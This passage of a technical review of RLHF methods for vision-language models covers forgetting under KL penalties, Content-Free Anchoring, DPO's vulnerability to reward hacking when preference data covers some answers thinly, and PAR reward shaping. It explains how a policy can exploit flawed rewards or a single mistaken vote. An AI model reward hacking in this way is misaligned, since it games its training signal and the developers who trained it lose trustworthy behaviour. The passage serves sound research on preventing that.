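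Studies disagree on how well KL divergence on the training questions predicts forgetting. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that it is a reliable predictor regardless of the training algorithm. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and drops in performance on other tasks, and some models with a larger divergence forgot less.

An average over many benchmarks can also hide forgetting. In *CFA*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters on one subject at a time. The counting score fell by up to 67% relative to the original model, while gains elsewhere kept the average nearly flat. They therefore report the average change over the $k$ benchmarks that lost the most. If five scores change by −60%, −5%, +20%, +20% and +25%, the overall average is zero, but the average over the worst $k$ is −60% for $k = 1$ and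 −32.5% for $k = 2$.

Content-Free Anchoring penalizes differences between the policy's and the reference model's next-token predictions on sequences of random tokens instead of training questions. These sequences contain no images or meaningful text, yet in each of nine combinations of subject and model size, the largest loss on any benchmark was between 0.1% and 9.1%. Every competing method, including GRPO with a KL penalty, lost at least 36% on some benchmark. This is strong evidence that a penalty can protect abilities outside the training data. But the method addresses forgetting and may not prevent reward hacking, because a policy could stay close to the reference model on random text while exploiting a flawed reward on photographs.

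### When few votes cover an answer

DPO-like methods can also learn the wrong preference while staying close to the reference model. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, trace this to answers that appear in very few preference pairs. Human votes are partly random. Under the Bradley-Terry model, which DPO assumes, an answer whose reward is one point lower still wins 27% of the time. This randomness averages out over hundreds of votes, but some answers may get only one.

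In Type I reward hacking, a poor answer wins its only comparison by chance. Suppose many pairs show that "ten to three" is a good answer to a question about the time on a kitchen clock, but one careless annotator prefers "a quarter past ten". If no other pair contains the wrong time, nothing in the data corrects the mistake. DPO can keep lowering its loss on that pair by making the wrong time more probable relative to the right one. The parameter $\beta$ changes the size of the updates but not their direction.

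Rashidinejad and Tian prove that this can happen even when the policy can't move far from the reference model. Their example has three possible answers with true rewards between 0 and 1. The policy trained by DPO has at least about a 10% chance of earning a true reward more than 0.15 below that of the best available policy, whatever the value of $\beta$ and the number of preference pairs. The policies in the proof can make one answer at most $e$ (about 2.7) times as likely as another, so if the reference model gives all three answers equally often, the KL divergence can't exceed about 0.12.

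Type II reward hacking is the opposite error, in which a good answer loses by chance. The reference model may already read the clock correctly, but one mistaken vote against the right time can teach the policy to avoid that answer. The policy then loses this ability because the data contain too little evidence about it. In a second proof, the reference model is already the best policy available, but DPO makes it worse by more than 0.1 points, again with a probability of at least about 10%.

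The proofs describe possible cases rather than typical ones. A large vision-language model also generalizes from similar pairs, which may correct an error or spread it. Rashidinejad and Tian's method, POWER-DL, learns mainly from well-covered answers and gradually adjusts doubtful labels until they stop affecting the policy. They tested it only on text models, where it scored up to 13 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, and maintained or improved mathematical reasoning.

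### Limiting the reward

Instead of strengthening the KL penalty, developers can limit how much reward any answer earns. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose Preference as Reward, or PAR:

$$r_{\mathrm{PAR}} = \sigma(r - r_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score for the policy's answer and $r_{\mathrm{ref}}$ its score for an answer by the reference model. The result is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the new answer beats the reference answer. An advantage of 2 points gives 0.88 and an advantage of 6 gives 0.998, so extreme scores add little reward. The rare answer worth 1,000 points in the earlier example would earn at most 1.

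PAR preserves the reward model's ranking of answers. In the padded-answer example, if the reference answer scores 1.0, PAR gives the grounded answer 0.50 and the padded one 0.62. With $\beta = 0.1$, the padded answer's probability falls from 0.94 to 0.27. Raising $\beta$ to about 0.4 without PAR would do the same. For small reward differences, PAR acts much like a stronger KL penalty, and its distinct advantage is that it limits large rewards.

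Fu and colleagues tested PAR on text-only models. When they trained Gemma2-2B with ordinary PPO, its proxy reward kept rising while its answers got worse, until it won only 0.1% of length-adjusted comparisons with the model from before PPO. With PAR, it won 70.8%, and with rewards rescaled by their minimum and maximum, it won 67.0%. With ODIN, a method that separates length from quality, it won none, and its answers were about four times as long as before PPO. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also reduced reward hacking, so a weak penalty partly explains why ordinary PPO failed.

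PAR helped less with GRPO than with PPO. The researchers think PAR mainly helps by stabilizing PPO's value model, which predicts very large rewards poorly. GRPO has no value model. Many recent vision-language models are trained with GRPO, so PAR may help them less than these PPO results suggest.
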